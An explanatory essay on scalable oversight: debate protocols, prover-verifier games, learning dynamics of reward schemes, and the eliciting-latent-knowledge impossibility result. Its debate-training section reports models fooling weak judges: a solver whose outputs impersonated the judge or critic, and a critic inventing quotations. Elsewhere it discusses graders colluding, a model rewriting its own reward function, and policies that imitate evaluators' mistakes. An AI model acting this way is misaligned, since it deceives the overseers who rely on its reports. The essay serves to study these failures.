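A count up to a million would take about 20 such steps, and the judge would still check only one number. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect play, a judge of modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

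### Why the honest side wins in every equilibrium

Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would try to tell the truth in all Nash equilibria, but they did not prove it. Part of the claim follows from the rewards. Let *V(a, b)* be Alice's chance of winning when she plays strategy *a* and Bob plays *b*. All equilibria of the game give her the same chance:

1. Take any two equilibria, (*a*, *b*) and (*a′*, *b′*).
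2. In the first, Alice cannot gain by switching to *a′*, so *V(a, b)* ≥ *V(a′, b)*.
3. In the second, Bob cannot gain by switching to *b*. His gain would be Alice's loss, so *V(a′, b)* ≥ *V(a′, b′)*.
4. Together these give *V(a, b)* ≥ *V(a′, b′)*. The same argument with the equilibria swapped gives the reverse, so the two are equal.

Suppose Alice is defending the true answer and has an honest strategy *h* that wins whatever Bob does. In any equilibrium she does at least as well as she would with *h*, so she wins. She can secure the full reward alone, unlike an honest grader in the three-grader vote. The debaters also have no motive to collude, because the rewards are zero-sum and they cannot both gain by agreeing on a false answer.

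The argument extends to debaters that choose their own answers. Suppose the two roles are symmetric, so each side's equilibrium chance of winning is 1/2. Suppose also that honest play beats a false answer with probability *w*, which is more than 1/2, and wins at least half the time against a true one. If Bob gave false answers in a share *q* of debates, Alice could switch to honest play and win with probability of at least

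1/2 + *q*(*w* − 1/2).

This is more than 1/2 unless *q* is 0, so no equilibrium contains false answers. But honesty may not be a dominant strategy. If *w* is 0.8, a trick might still win 95% of the time against one particular opponent. Debate therefore aims more at the second design target, that every equilibrium be good, than at the first.

All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The debater must be able to find the winning honest strategy, and the judge must be able to follow it. If some dishonest strategy always wins instead, for example because the judge believes whoever writes more, the same proof shows that the dishonest side wins in every equilibrium.

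### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob won the argument about primes because he could tell which half of Alice's count was wrong. Suppose instead that Alice claims a huge number *N* is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that *N* is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and no known method finds them quickly. Alice divides the possible factors up to the square root of *N* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false but has to guess which one, and Alice then splits the range he picks into ten more. After three rounds, the chance that his chosen range still contains a factor is one in a thousand.

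This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a debater breaks an easy question into subclaims so hard that nobody can locate the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that the problem arose naturally in earlier experiments. The equilibrium argument still holds, but Bob's winning strategy requires factoring *N*, so lying wins among the strategies the models can carry out.

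*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had already addressed part of this difficulty. In the original theory of debate, the honest debater might need an exponential number of computing steps. In the paper's protocol, it needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. But a debater must write out the complete argument in a form a human could check, instead of focusing on one disputed step.

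### Prover and estimator

The 2025 protocol still zooms in, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, argues for an answer, and Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each of her claims is.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states a probability that the true answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into a few subclaims.
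3. Bob assigns probabilities to every combination of true and false subclaims. These imply a probability for the claim they support.
4. If Alice said "too low", she earns the implied probability minus Bob's earlier one. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse. "About right" earns nothing.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues with that one.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict takes the place of the implied probability.

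Bob loses whatever Alice earns. The reward weights grow each round, so exposing an error late outweighs any earlier losses.

Suppose Alice's claim is true and rests on two true subclaims, but Bob gives it a probability of 0.2. Alice says "too low". If Bob then treats the subclaims as independent and rates each at 0.9, the implied probability is 0.81 and Alice earns 0.61 times the weight for that round. Bob could stay consistent by rating them at 0.4 and 0.5. Alice then earns nothing in that round, but she picks the subclaim rated 0.4, says "too low" again, and earns 0.6 when the judge finds it true.

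Now suppose Alice is lying, and exactly one of ten subclaims is false, but neither player knows which. Bob can report that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This implies a probability of 0 for the main claim, which matches his first estimate, so Alice earns nothing for inconsistency. His estimate for any subclaim she picks is 0.9. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.9 with probability 0.1, so her average gain is zero.

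The protocol also needs a stability assumption, because an honest argument might depend on tiny differences in Bob's estimates. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The claim that most studies support the drug is stable with ρ = 4. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has ρ = 10, since an error in any step invalidates it.

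Leaving aside small failure probabilities, the main theorem has two parts. With *d* as the depth of the argument:

- **An honest prover can win.** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- **A dishonest prover cannot gain much.** Against any Alice, there is a Bob that holds her average reward to her share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small amount η. The computation he needs is a fixed multiple of hers.

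Alice needs a stable argument only to get a true answer accepted. If she has none, the protocol rejects the answer, which makes the protocol less useful but still safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and saving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The payoffs in this game are small. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 4, an always-honest prover is guaranteed only about 0.001, and one that is wrong on a tenth of questions can lose as little as 0.0001. To detect a loss that small, η must be below 0.0001. Bob's computation grows with 1/η², which is then more than 100 million, and by a further factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

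A second theorem covers *Stackelberg equilibria*, in which one player commits to a strategy knowing that the other will see it and give its best reply. Alice leads here because the proof builds Bob's strategy from hers. In every such equilibrium, she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if the assumptions about her argument each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions and the players come equally close to their best strategies. To guarantee fewer than 5% wrong answers with ρ = 4 and *d* = 4, the theorem requires that fraction to be at most about one in 100,000.

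The result assumes that neither player randomises, and under that assumption it also covers Nash equilibria. In a zero-sum game, Alice's equilibrium strategy is the best one she could commit to, because any other strategy would earn her no more against Bob's current play, and if Bob switched to his best reply, she would earn the same or less.

The preprint's main proof of the theorem contained an error, which came from defining stability through conditional probabilities. A July 2026 version corrects it.

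### Who commits first

Debate uses a second model to help the judge. In a *prover–verifier game*, only one model argues, and the judge, or *verifier*, is a player with its own reward. The verifier is rewarded for correct verdicts, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier says yes, even if yes is wrong. The game is not zero-sum, since both players want a yes when yes is correct, so different equilibria can have very different results. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* that the order of moves in such a game determines whether bad equilibria exist.

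Suppose 60% of solutions are correct, and a correct solution has a proof that the verifier can check, while a wrong one has none. The prover can either send the proof whenever there is one or always send noise. The verifier can accept only solutions with valid proofs, accept everything or reject everything. Each cell shows the verifier's average reward, then the prover's:

| | Checks proofs | Accepts everything | Rejects everything |
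|---|---|---|---|
| **Prover sends proofs** | 1, 0.6 | 0.6, 1 | 0.4, 0 |
| **Prover sends noise** | 0.4, 0 | 0.6, 1 | 0.4, 0 |

When the prover and verifier move at the same time, the game has more than one equilibrium. In one, the prover sends proofs, the verifier checks them, and every verdict is right. In another, the prover sends noise, the verifier accepts everything, and 40% of verdicts are wrong. Neither player gains by changing alone, because the verifier can't learn anything from checking noise and the prover's claims are already always accepted. Checking becomes worthwhile only if the prover sends proofs more than a third of the time.

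The verifier commits first. If it commits to checking, the prover's best reply is to send proofs, and the verifier earns 1. It earns 0.6 if it commits to accepting everything and 0.4 if it commits to rejecting everything. It therefore chooses to check, and the bad equilibrium disappears.

The prover commits first. If it commits to sending proofs, the verifier checks them and the prover earns 0.6. If it commits to noise, the verifier accepts everything and the prover earns 1, so the prover chooses noise. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone".

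The outcome also depends on when the players see the problem. If the verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the problem, in theory it can pick the strategy that always gives that problem's answer, and it learns nothing about checking. Of the eight possible orders that Anil and colleagues examined, only two have only good equilibria. In both, the verifier commits to its strategy before the prover does and before the problem is revealed. Both results assume that a reliable way of checking exists and that the verifier can use it.

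Computing the prover's full reply to every change in the verifier takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn. They then tested the verifier by freezing it and training the prover further against it. In one task, the verifier could look at only parts of a 10 × 10 image and had to say whether it contained a blue plus sign. Its yes verdicts remained 100% correct against the improved prover, while those of a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover were never correct. These were the best of four runs on a toy problem. Pretraining the prover on the task helped, because its first messages then carried some information and the verifier was less likely to learn to ignore them.

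Training a language model to give checkable answers can make the answers less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two goals. It uses a fixed model to solve the problem and trains only a second model, which translates the solution into a form that is easier to check. The game's equilibria correspond to faithful translators that produce checkable solutions. In the experiments, training was stable and solutions became easier to follow without a loss of accuracy, though the improvement was not measured with human readers.

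### What debate training has produced

The equilibrium result is only one step in an argument that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists four claims that such an argument would need: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate means being mostly honest, the system stays honest after deployment, and the setting tolerates some errors. The theorems above are relevant to the second claim.

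Early training results were modest. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, with no such gain when a single model argued without an opponent.

In a larger test from August 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class at Google DeepMind on hard maths problems. The model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's final answer was correct and did not change during training. Alice's reward was the share of eight judge votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. In a comparison run, the judge saw only Alice's solution. Both runs used the answer key only to measure results,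 while a third run used it as the reward.

| Training reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, but its larger benefit was stability. Kenton and colleagues measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Without a critic, this correlation fell steadily as Alice learned to fool the judge, and her accuracy fell too. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. With a critic, the correlation held up for much longer and Alice kept her accuracy. This difference matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key could not tell when to stop critic-free training.

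Some of the results match the equilibrium prediction. When the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and she reached a similar peak accuracy. Bob's behaviour also fits. The equilibrium argument implies a correct verdict but not honest criticism, because a critic bound to lose when Alice is right has no reason to concede. Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded and instead quibbled over the wording of problems, which seldom won him a majority of the votes.

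The premise failed in early runs that put no limit on the length of Bob's criticism. He wrote more and more and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions. They contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

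Weakening the judge had a similar effect. When the judge had to give its verdict in under 50 words without reasoning first, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a turn to reply restored her accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge.

A frozen judge resembles a verifier that has committed first, but the theory also requires it to commit to a sound way of checking. Kenton and colleagues tested this second requirement in a further experiment, where they used the answer key to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict, whichever side it favoured. Bob learned to do this only slowly, though he learned to classify solutions correctly when he acted as the judge himself.

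*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a similar condition without any training. Five pairings of models were tested on programming and visual puzzles. In three pairings, a critic raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points, and in the other two it had no effect. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated the criticisms as claims to verify rather than just summarising them.

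## Whether learning reaches the intended equilibrium

The theorems about debate, scoring rules and voting describe equilibria. A training run starts away from equilibrium and moves in small steps, so even a scheme whose only equilibrium is the right one may give wrong results for a long time. Sandholm (2004), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, makes this point about taxes on traffic and pollution. A planner who knew everyone's preferences could set prices that make efficient behaviour an equilibrium, but would still not know whether people would reach it.

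### A bound for learners with low regret

A participant's *regret* is how much more it would have earned per round, on average, by always making the single report that was best in hindsight. *No-regret learning* is any method that drives regret towards zero. In a simple example, the participant is more likely to choose a report the more that report would have earned in past rounds.

Such learners may never settle on a Nash equilibrium, but a secure scheme still limits how often they produce wrong results. Saijo and colleagues don't state the bound below. It is an inference from their proof ruling out bad correlated equilibria. That proof compares each participant's play only with telling the truth, and regret includes that comparison.

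Suppose that *n* participants with fixed true preferences *t* use a direct scheme for many rounds, and that the number of possible reports is finite. Suppose also that the outcome rule is strategy-proof and has the rectangular property.

1. In each round, participant *i*'s loss is what it would have gained by switching to the truth, *vᵢ(f(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) − vᵢ(f(r))*. Because the rule is strategy-proof, this is never negative.
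2. The truth is one of the fixed reports that regret considers, so a participant with regret of at most *R* has an average loss of at most *R*. The losses of all *n* participants add up to at most *nR* per round.
3. Whenever the result is wrong, the rectangular property means that at least one participant has a positive loss. Let δ be the smallest value, over all wrong results, of the largest individual loss.
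4. If a share *w* of rounds has a wrong result, the total loss per round is at least *w*δ. So *w*δ ≤ *nR*, and

*w* ≤ *nR*/δ.

If two participants each have an average regret of 0.01 per round, and the smallest loss from lying, δ, is 0.1, then at most 20% of results are wrong. The share reaches 20% if one participant loses 0.1 in a tenth of the rounds and the other loses 0.1 in a different tenth. The same argument holds when true preferences change from round to round, as long as regret is measured against always telling the truth and δ is the smallest loss over all possible preferences.

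Getting regret that low takes many rounds. With two possible reports and rewards between 0 and 1, the standard guarantee for the method described above limits regret to at most √(ln 2/(2*T*)) after *T* rounds, provided the learner sees what both reports would have earned. This bound falls to 0.01 after about 3,500 rounds. Cutting the share of wrong results from 20% to 5% takes 16 times as many rounds, about 55,000.

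For the three graders who earn 1 for a right majority verdict, δ is zero, because when all three vote wrong, no grader can raise its reward by switching its vote alone. Their regret can be zero while every verdict is wrong. If each grader earns 1 for its own correct vote, δ is 1, and regret of 0.01 allows a false vote in at most 3% of rounds.

On a continuous scale, δ is also zero because tiny errors barely reduce the payoff, but regret still limits their size. When Carol and Dan misreport their ideal numbers by *c* and *d* in the Groves scheme, they lose *c*²/2 and *d*²/2, and the chosen number is off by (*c* + *d*)/2. The square of that error is at most the sum of the two losses. If each has regret of 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.02, or a typical error of about 0.14 when their ideals are 2 and 8.

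The bound applies to the run as a whole, so a developer who picked a round at random would have at most a 20% chance of getting a wrong result. The last round, which normally supplies the finished model, could be worse than average.

### When honesty earns nothing extra

Ties slow learning down even when they don't stop it. A common model of gradual learning is the *replicator dynamic*, in which a strategy's log-odds rise at a rate equal to its advantage in reward. In the three-grader vote, honesty's advantage is 2*q*(1 − *q*) when each of the other graders votes "fail" with probability *q*. If all three start at the same *q*, the time they need to reach 50% is:

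| Starting chance of an honest vote | Paid for the majority verdict | Paid for own vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 54 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 6.9 |

The graders do escape the bad equilibrium in this model, because each honest vote makes the others' honest votes slightly more useful. But if another part of training adds a bonus of just 0.01 for voting "pass", perhaps because raters like agreeable models, graders that start with less than about 0.5% honest votes become less honest over time and stay in the bad equilibrium. The same bonus barely affects graders rewarded for their own votes, because their advantage from honesty is 1.

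Learning can also eliminate the situations in which honesty earns more than lying. Suppose a grader always earns 1 for an honest report, while a false report earns 1 if nobody reviews it and 0 if a reviewer does. The reviewer loses 1 by reviewing and gains nothing. Honesty is a dominant strategy for the grader. But if the reviewer starts by reviewing half of the reports and both learn at the same speed, the reviewer mostly stops reviewing before the grader has learned much. In the replicator dynamic, the grader's odds of being honest converge to exactly twice their starting value, so a grader that starts out honest 10% of the time ends up honest about 18% of the time.

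Cabrales and Ponti (2000), in *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics*, found this problem in a scheme by the economist Tomas Sjöström. Each participant reports its own preferences and those of its two neighbours. Lying about oneself lowers a participant's payoff only when the other participants' reports contradict each other throughout. Because contradictions also make participants lose their whole allocation, participants learn to avoid them, which weakens the incentive to be truthful about oneself. Cabrales and Ponti prove that learning can end at untruthful equilibria even if every possible report starts with positive probability. Their proof covers every process in a class that includes the replicator dynamic, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread faster.

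The result reverses if participants always move towards their best reply, however small its advantage. They then end up reporting truthfully from every such starting point. The grader in the example would keep moving towards honesty as long as there was any chance of a review.

Some schemes with weakly dominated strategies still work under gradual learning, so a designer has to check the particular scheme. *Evolutionary Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies* (Bernergård and Mohlin, 2019) gives conditions under which such learning eliminates these strategies, and applies the conditions to price competition between two firms and to first-price auctions.

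### Bidders who mislead their own software

Ties have an odd consequence in second-price auctions when software bids for people. Suppose the object is worth 10 to Ann and 6 to Bob, and each has a learning agent that follows the replicator dynamic. Ann's agent chooses between bids of 4 and 10, and Bob's between 2 and 6. Each agent is equally likely to make either bid at the start.

Ann's agent learns to bid 10 every time. Once it does, Bob's agent loses whatever it bids, so it stops learning, and some of its bids are still stuck at 2. Ann pays Bob's bid, so she gains if his agent stops learning early. She can bring this about by telling her own agent that the object is worth more than it is, which makes it learn to bid high faster:

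| Value Ann gives her agent | How often Bob's agent ends up bidding 6 | Ann's average price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (true) | 65% | 4.59 |
| 20 | 55% | 4.19 |

Kolumbus and Nisan (2022), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, showed through theory and simulations that people can gain by misreporting their values to their own agents in second-price auctions, but that honest reporting is a dominant strategy in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. A scheme that is strategy-proof when people use it directly may therefore stop being so when learning algorithms act for them.

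### Prices that move with behaviour

To reach equilibrium, Sandholm proposes charging people according to everyone's current behavior. In the simplest case, drivers choose between a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow one that takes *x* hours when a share *x* of drivers use it. Without a toll, everyone takes the narrow road and spends an hour. The average time is lowest, at 45 minutes, when half of the drivers take each road.

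Each additional driver on the narrow road delays the others by *x* hours in total, so the planner charges a toll worth *x* hours. Travel time and toll on the narrow road then add up to 2*x* hours. This is more than on the wide road when over half of the drivers take the narrow one, so some leave it, and less when under half do, so others join. Traffic moves towards the efficient split from any starting point, and the planner doesn't need to know in advance what that split is.

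In general, the toll makes each person's gain from switching equal to the total gain to everyone, so any switch that benefits the person making it also raises the total. Sandholm proves that efficient behaviour is globally stable under a wide class of learning processes if the total shared benefit is a concave function of behaviour, which means it has no separate peaks where learning could get stuck. The proof also requires that people's private tastes add to their payoffs separately from the effects of others. Lahkar and Mukherjee (2019) extend the approach to public goods, where people's choices help one another.

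Sandholm's scheme doesn't use reports, so it doesn't guarantee honesty. It suggests that in AI training, the designer could recalculate rewards from the models' current behaviour and check that each rewarded change also improves the overall result.

### Circling an equilibrium

If the only equilibrium requires participants to randomise, as it does for the solver and auditor, gradual learning may circle it without reaching it. Suppose one player chooses a number *x* to make *x* × *y* large, and another chooses *y* to make it small. The only equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, so after 100 steps they are 64% further away than when they started.

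In zero-sum games, the average of no-regret learners' play over time approaches an equilibrium. But a developer usually deploys the latest version of a model, which may be anywhere on a cycle around that equilibrium.

*Regularisation* can stop the circling. It adds a penalty for moving away from a reference point, such as the model's behaviour before this stage of training. If we add a pull towards zero to each player's gradient above, equal to 0.2 times the player's distance from zero, the players spiral inwards and their distance from zero falls by 78% after 100 steps.

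### A unique equilibrium that is wrong

A strong enough penalty can also leave a game with only one equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be the wrong one. Suppose the three graders from the earlier example, each of whom gets a reward of 1 when the majority verdict is right, start out voting "fail" on only 1% of wrong solutions that are confidently written. The penalty is 0.2 times the KL divergence from that starting policy.

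1. An honest vote can never be worth more than 1. Even at that value, the penalty would keep each grader's chance of voting "fail" below about 60%.
2. If no grader votes "fail" more than 60% of the time, the other two split at most 60% of the time. With that smaller incentive, each grader's best policy is to vote "fail" at most 17% of the time.
3. Repeating the argument lowers the limit to 4%, then 1.5%, and it settles at about 1.1%.

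With the penalty, the only equilibrium has each grader voting "fail" about 1.1% of the time, and the panel passes the wrong solution more than 99.9% of the time. A good equilibrium existed without the penalty. If the starting policy had voted "fail" half the time, the same penalty would allow an equilibrium in which each grader votes "fail" 82% of the time and the verdict is right 91% of the time.

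Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) use regularisation in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which trains a language model against competing policies. A preference model fitted to people's choices predicts which of two responses people would prefer. The language model is trained to produce responses that people would prefer to those of any rival policy. The algorithm's latest policy, not only the average of its policies, converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game.

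Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, but the reference model gives A only 10% of the time. Choosing A over B raises the chance of winning a comparison by 0.1, whatever the rival does. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the unique equilibrium gives A 23% of the time. Lowering the weight to 0.02 raises A's share to 94%. But if A is a flattering falsehood and B is the truth, the lower weight makes the outcome worse. Convergence to a unique equilibrium is not evidence that the preferences were right. The convergence claim for the determinant scheme is similarly limited, because it holds only close to a truthful policy, so the result depends on where training begins.

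### What people do in the laboratory

In *Secure Implementation Experiments*, Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006) tested whether removing bad equilibria makes people more truthful. They compared a pivotal scheme, which has many equilibria, with a Groves scheme, which has only one. Two of the experimenters, 西條 and 大和 (2007), give the details in a Japanese article, *セキュア遂行*.

Four sessions of 20 people, two for each scheme, were divided between universities in Tokyo and the United States. Participants met someone new in each round, for 8 rounds in Tokyo and 10 in the United States. Each chose one of 25 numbered options after reading a table of payoffs. Nobody explained the schemes' rules to them, so misunderstanding the rules did not cause any failure.

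In the pivotal scheme, the project was worth −6 to one person and 8 to the other, so it should have gone ahead. Of the 625 possible pairs of choices, 162 were equilibria with the right decision and 165 were equilibria with the wrong one. In the Groves scheme, the two people wanted quantities of 12 and 17, and the only equilibrium was for both to report honestly.

| Result (180 pairs of choices per scheme) | Pivotal scheme | Groves scheme |
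|---|---|---|
| Both played a dominant strategy | 90 (50%) | 146 (81%) |
| Other equilibrium, right decision | 60 | none exist |
| Other equilibrium, wrong decision | 1 | none exist |
| Not an equilibrium | 29 | 34 |

People played truthfully much more often under the secure scheme, but the wrong outcomes under the pivotal scheme did not come from people settling into bad equilibria. The project failed in 30 pairs, and in 29 of them the choices were not an equilibrium. In later rounds, about nine in ten pairs played equilibrium strategies, nearly always with the right result. 西條 and 大和 note that learning could still get stuck at a bad equilibrium, but ten rounds against changing partners may be too few to show it. The two treatments differed in their payoffs, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of having a single equilibrium.

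Saijo and colleagues suggest another explanation for earlier failures, that people lost little by deviating from their dominant strategies. *The Pivotal Mechanism Revisited* (Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber, 2011) cites one experiment in which under 10% of participants reported their true value, with no improvement over time, and another in which nearly half did so after seeing detailed payoff tables.

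Gantner and colleagues also tested whether groups would find a profitable joint lie. In groups of five, three people shared the same preferences and could get their way on two of four projects by exaggerating as much as possible. All participants knew each other's preferences. Over ten rounds, participants colluded little when they could not communicate, but collusion took hold and grew when the members of each side could chat. This suggests that a shared communication channel may matter more than repeated play for collusion among AI graders, although copies of the same model might coordinate without one.

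People also misreport under schemes in which honesty is the only best strategy. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) studied a scoring rule that pays for stated probabilities through a lottery, so that honesty is best even for people who dislike risk. They told participants the true probability, so an honest answer required no judgement. When the incentives were clearly explained, more than 40% of reports were false, usually because they were too close to the middle of the scale, and only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. Participants were most truthful when the researchers withheld numerical details of the incentives.

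Whether people follow the best strategy also depends on how a scheme presents their choices. Bidders in a rising-price auction usually drop out close to their true value, but many bidders in a sealed second-price auction misreport theirs, even though the best strategy is the same. The economist Shengwu Li explains the difference by how little reasoning the rising-price auction requires. While the price is below a bidder's value, staying in can't lead to a loss and quitting guarantees no gain, so the bidder doesn't need to think through what others might do.

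Language models seem to share this weakness. In simulated auctions with GPT-4 models, bids were closer to the theoretical predictions in rising-price auctions than in sealed ones, and instructions that encouraged the models to consider the effects of changing their bids improved their play considerably. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones may work out a dominant strategy when a prompt explains the rules. But a model trained on rewards alone is more like the participants with payoff tables. It learns from the rewards its reports earn, so it learns little when differences in reward are small or rare.

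### Checking a training run

Two tests can show whether training has reached an equilibrium and whether it is the right one.

A designer can measure the gain from the best deviation by freezing all the participants but one, training that one further, and seeing how much its average reward rises. A large gain means the system has not reached an equilibrium. The designer should also calculate the reward that truthfulness would have earned in the same rounds, since the difference between that and the actual reward goes directly into the bound *nR*/δ. The estimate must be precise. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, an average needs about 10,000 independent samples for a standard error of 0.005.

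Repeating the measurement at several points in training helps detect circling, because the final model might by chance show a small gain when earlier ones had large gains, or the reverse.

A low gain from deviating can't distinguish a good equilibrium from a bad one. For example, three graders stuck at a unanimous "pass" would each gain nothing by deviating. The designer therefore needs to train from several starting policies to see whether they lead to the same result, and to check whether that result is right on some tasks with known answers.

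Random starts may miss a bad equilibrium. If 10% of starting points lead to it, a developer needs 29 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Starting some runs at the suspected bad equilibrium takes less compute. For example, a developer can first train all the graders to pass confident but wrong solutions, then check whether the scheme leads them away from doing so. If training uses regularisation, the designer should keep the reference policy fixed in one set of runs and vary it in another. Otherwise, all the runs might end in the same place only because the penalty pulled them there.

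## How a trained model can differ from the player the theory assumes

A training run can pass the tests just described and still produce a model that answers dishonestly in use, because the tests cover only the questions and rewards used in training. The theory behind the tests also assumes a player that has settled preferences, chooses its report independently, considers every alternative and can always work out which is best. Trained models can differ from this player in each of these ways.

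### Reward and what the model aims at

A bidder wants the painting before the auctioneer sets any rules, but a language model has no such prior desire for its reward. Training raises the probability of reports that earned more reward than others, which doesn't require the resulting policy to pursue reward. TurnTrout's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* made this argument against predictions that reinforcement learning must by definition create reward-seekers. It defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward.

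Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" in a similarly limited sense. Training gives a model an incentive towards a behaviour when training locally raises the probability of that behaviour, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Much of the theory still holds under this definition. If truth is strictly dominant, an honest report earns more on average than any other report the model makes in training, so training reinforces it. Predictions about new situations are less reliable. An economist can work out how a bidder will act under different rules from knowing that it wants money, but a developer cannot do the same for a policy from knowing only that it earned reward under the old rules.

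Researchers disagree about how often trained models pursue reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. TurnTrout now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. His reason is that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

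In an Anthropic experiment that TurnTrout cites, researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That experiment tested for tampering, but no reliable test exists for whether a model chooses ordinary-looking actions because they raise its reward. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. A direct test would give the model a clear choice between getting more reward and finishing the task, across many kinds of task.

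### Two policies with the same training record

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) addresses this uncertainty with a proof. It studies how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts that the questioner cannot observe. The paper calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the model considers most likely.

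Their first result is encouraging. If a model is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones, so rewarding correct answers also rewards honesty. The difficulty comes from questions outside training. Suppose a model judges whether programs are correct, and a human engineer grades its answers:

1. The engineer rewards an answer that matches the engineer's own best judgement.
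2. One possible policy reports what the model believes about the program. Another predicts what the engineer would say. Friedl and colleagues call the second an *evaluation simulator*.
3. The engineer makes no mistakes on the training programs, so both policies give the same answers and earn full reward.
4. Outside training, some program has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. There the two policies give different answers.
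5. A training method that accepts any policy with top performance in training may therefore produce either one.

If there are 10,000 training programs, both policies score 10,000. If users later submit harder programs and the engineer would misjudge 5% of them, the honest policy gets all the harder programs right, while the simulator gets 95% right and makes mistakes the engineer can't catch. Training on more programs like the original 10,000 would still give the two policies equal scores.

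Making honesty strictly dominant does not make an honest policy earn more than the simulator in training, because the simulator's reports there are all honest too. A unique equilibrium determines the reports on the training questions, but not which policy produced them.

The result is worse if the engineer makes training mistakes that the model can learn to predict. Every fully capable model then becomes a simulator, because matching the mistakes earns more reward than telling the truth. The checker biased toward confident writing makes this kind of mistake. If the mistakes are unpredictable, honesty can still be the best policy.

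Friedl and colleagues use this argument to separate their problem from mechanism design. An auctioneer takes the bidder's preferences as fixed, arranges one particular situation in which the bidder does best by revealing them, and must hand over the object every time. A developer wants a deployed model to answer questions honestly even when no reward follows. Training must therefore shape the agent so that its honesty carries over to deployment. Rewarding a fixed agent for the truth on each occasion would not solve the problem as they define it.

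The theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but it does not estimate how likely that is. It applies to methods that judge a model only by its behaviour and do not favour one best-performing policy over another. It does not cover feedback based on the model's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a direction for research. They offer no solution, and they assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

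*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes one response. The developer trains the model under several strengths of oversight, with the strength included in the input, and in deployment asks for the behaviour suited to an ideal evaluator. The method relies on evidence that models hold knowledge their answers don't always express, such as their frequent ability to estimate whether their own answers are correct. But moving from the strongest evaluator in training to an ideal one requires extrapolating beyond the training data, so the impossibility result still applies.

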